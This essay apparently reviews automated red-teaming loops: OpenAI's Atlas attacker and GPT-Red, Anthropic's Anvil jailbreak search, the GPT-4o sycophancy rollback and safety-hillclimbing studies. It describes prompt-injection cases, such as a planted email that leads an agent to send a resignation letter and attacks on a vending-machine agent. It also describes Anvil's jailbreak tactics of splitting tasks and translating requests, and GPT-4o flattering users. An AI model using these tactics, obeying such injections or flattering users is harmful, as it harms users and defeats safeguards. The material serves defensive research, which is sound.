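Each time the attacker that OpenAI built for its browser agent, Atlas, tries a draft injection in the simulator, it receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, rather than just a verdict of success or failure. The record can show how close a failed draft came to succeeding, so even a run of failures gives the attacker useful information.

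OpenAI gives its attacker access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't read, and expects this to help the attacker find weaknesses first. But an attack refined against one version's reasoning may depend on that version's quirks, which can lead to selector overfitting.

The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The attacker discovered a new class of injections, prompting a December 2025 security update that gave all Atlas users a newly trained agent.

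Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these there were, or how many human strategies the attacker missed.

OpenAI can also imitate attacks that it detects in real use and feed them into the loop. These come from the part of the target distribution that OpenAI can detect, so they could correct for differences between mined attacks and real ones. The account is good evidence that the loop finds real weaknesses, but it includes no failure rates from before and after the update, so it doesn't show how much safer the new agent was.

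### GPT-Red and its population of defenders

OpenAI published more figures about its next attacker, GPT-Red. In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red together with a varied group of defenders, using about as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs. Each training scenario specifies what counts as a successful attack and what the attacker controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. The defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and for completing their original task, so a defender can't do well by ignoring everything it reads.

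OpenAI co-trained GPT-Red with its own group of defenders, then used the finished attacker to write injections for training the production model, GPT-5.6. There was also a slower loop across releases, since OpenAI had used earlier, weaker versions of the attacker in training every production model since GPT-5.3.

OpenAI rebuilt a public prompt-injection contest to test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios. GPT-Red and human red teamers separately wrote attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%. This is good evidence that GPT-Red had not merely fitted its training scenarios, but a success rate doesn't measure how many tactics the attacker used.

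GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside simulation. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

The main result for the defender is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The announcement gives only this ratio, so the failure rate could have fallen from 6% to 1% or from 0.06% to 0.01%. The earlier model had probably trained against a predecessor of GPT-Red, so the ratio may compare two passes of the loop rather than training with and without it. Other changes to the models over those four months could also have contributed.

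GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections. This rate is averaged over attempts, whereas the 84% is a share of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real failures probably cluster in a few scenarios, which would make the risk higher in those and lower in the rest.

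OpenAI also measured the 0.05% using the attacker that helped train the model. The test scenarios were kept out of training, so the result shows whether the defence carries over to new situations but not to new attackers. The announcement gives some evidence from other attack sets. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds 97% accuracy on several benchmarks of injections hidden in web pages and developer tools. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning once succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10%, but an early version of GPT-Red discovered that class of attack. OpenAI doesn't say who or what wrote the attacks in its hardest benchmark, and it gives no result for human red teamers against GPT-5.6.

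The announcement contains no measure of attack diversity either. OpenAI argues that stronger defenders force GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks. This is plausible, but in smaller co-training experiments, some attackers found diverse attacks and others found only a narrow range. OpenAI has had ways to test the claim since at least 2024, when it published research on measuring and rewarding diversity.

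OpenAI says that it designed targeted tests for over-refusal and found the model's normal capabilities unaffected, but it gives no rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes an Anthropic safeguard that screens conversations, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Real traffic is the right place to measure over-refusal, though a low overall rate can hide a high rate on an uncommon subject. If all those refusals fell on a subject that made up 1% of requests, the safeguard would be refusing 5% of requests on that subject.

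### Anvil and three ways to test a repair

Anthropic's loop relies on search by a general-purpose model. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its former safety targets, lists the goal as completed in October. The test used eight questions and three generations of the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. An automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

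*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes Anvil, the system Anthropic presented in November. Anvil runs many independent sessions of Anthropic's model Claude in parallel. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or writing in another language. Each session adjusts its next request to the target's replies and keeps looking for wording that the classifier lets through. Researchers use the results to improve the safeguards, then run Anvil on the new version.

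Anvil, an automated attacker, relies mainly on abilities that Claude already has. Its tactics are therefore less likely to narrow through repeated rewards for successful attacks, but a search can still rely on only a few tactics. Anvil got protected models to complete 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous automated system. It mainly split tasks into parts that looked harmless, or reworded and translated a request until the model accepted it.

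Anthropic compared Anvil's tactics with those of people in the biological tests. Claude summarised samples of attacks from both and sorted them into 54 strategies. People and Anvil shared 30 of these, people alone found 18, and Anvil alone found 6. Some of the overlap may come from the opening strategies that researchers supplied. Anvil found fewer strategies than people did but was the stronger attacker. It scored higher on average on 21 of the shared strategies, and those that only Anvil found had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people found.

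These counts permit a rough estimate of what both sides missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If people and Anvil had searched independently, and every strategy had been equally easy to find, the total would be about

$$\frac{48\times36}{30}\approx58,$$

which leaves about four strategies that neither side found. The true number is probably higher, because a strategy that is easy for people to find is likely to be easy for Claude too, and this inflates the overlap.

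A separate set of classifiers prevents people from extracting the private reasoning a model writes before it answers. To compare versions of these classifiers, researchers built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with an attack strategy that had worked before. Using the library cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order of strength. However, a library of past successes tends to favour later versions, because their developers already know the attacks in it.

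Anthropic therefore measured progress in three ways. It replayed fixed attacks, let Anvil adapt to the new classifiers, and tracked how often real users' attempts succeeded. 智东西 gives these results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
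| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The miss rate on fixed attacks fell almost eightyfold. An adaptive attacker still got through, but needed three to three and a half times as many requests. In real traffic, the success rate fell by a little over half on one model and to zero on the other. The units differ, so the sizes of these changes aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who looked only at the fixed attacks would have been too optimistic.

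Real traffic is the best of the three checks against selector overfitting, because neither Anvil nor its developers choose the attacks. But it can't show how much of the improvement came from Anvil, because Anthropic improved its defences in other ways during the same period, and it warns against giving Anvil all the credit. The attackers may also have changed, since people whose old methods stop working may give up or try something else.

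Outside red teamers provide another check because their attacks don't depend on which attacks Claude generates. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave US and UK government testers prototypes of its safeguards, along with models that had different levels of protection. The testers found weaknesses before the safeguards went live.

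### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed its focus on short-term feedback.

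An invented example shows how a modest change of weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.3 points above an agreeable one, while user ratings score it 0.5 points below. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the candid reply leads by

$$0.3(1-w)-0.5w=0.3-0.8w.$$

The agreeable reply wins once $w$ exceeds 37.5%. This happens whether the prompts come from a fixed list or an adaptive selector, so better prompt sampling wouldn't prevent it.

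The episode is therefore mainly a case of a flawed reward. It has an adaptive element, because users rate the current model's replies and choose which ones to rate. But OpenAI does not describe selecting prompts based on the model's results, or repeated rounds in which ratings of an increasingly agreeable model were used to train its successors. Such a loop could have formed if the update had stayed in place and ratings of its replies had been used to train the next one.

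Selection had a clearer role in the decision to release the model. OpenAI tests each candidate on a small share of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings had also been one of the signals used to train this model. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and it generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy.

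Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. These testers judged the model separately from users, and their doubts were OpenAI's only warning. OpenAI released the update anyway because the quantitative results were positive, a decision it later called wrong. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over such doubts even when user tests look good.

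### A safety score on unseen questions

Company accounts rarely separate the score that guided a loop from scores the loop didn't use. Skye and Eam (2026) did so in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, which reports a small experiment from November 2026 inspired by Anvil. They asked an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to make a model safe again without making it useless. The model was a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 that had lost its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

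The agent had 12 hours and a development set of 338 questions, which it could use without limit. It looked at the model's failures, wrote example conversations to correct them, fine-tuned the model and tested it again. Every attempt started from the same damaged model, so only what the agent had learned carried over. Another OpenAI model graded each answer three times. The combined score rewarded avoiding harmful help and answering harmless requests, among other things. A candidate qualified only if it raised refusals of harmless requests by no more than five percentage points.

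After the agent committed to one candidate, C53, the researchers tested it on 337 questions not used in the search. The table shows the results on this holdout set, with the last two columns as shares of all gradings.

| Model | Combined score | Harmful help | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Gemma release | 79.52 | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Damaged model | 45.51 | 70.9% | 0% |
| C53 | 93.30 | 0.2% | 7.2% |

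Most of the improvement carried over to new questions, but refusals rose by 7.2 points on the holdout set. To qualify, C53 had to keep that rise within five points on the development set. Skye and Eam show the development scores in a chart, so this limit gives the clearest numerical comparison between the two sets.

Selector overfitting would produce a difference in this direction, but so could chance. The holdout contained only 116 harmless questions, so the 7.2% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Some drop is also normal when a selector picks the best of many candidates. If 53 equally good candidates had independent random errors in their scores, the highest score would on average be about 2.3 standard errors too high. That candidate's score would tend to fall on a fresh test even if no candidate had learned anything specific to the development questions.

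The holdout was also an easy test, because its questions came from the same two benchmarks as the development set and the same model graded both. It could detect overfitting to particular questions, but not to the style of those benchmarks or to the grader's biases. Skye and Eam therefore recommend testing on unfamiliar kinds of scenarios and using human review.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a larger study of the same kind with stricter checks. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods and data for ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, and tuned each method on several benchmarks at once. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used for tuning, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models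 up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements carried over to all three. Selector overfitting therefore needn't erase the gains from a loop that tunes a model against its own test results, at least for failures that existing benchmarks already measure well.
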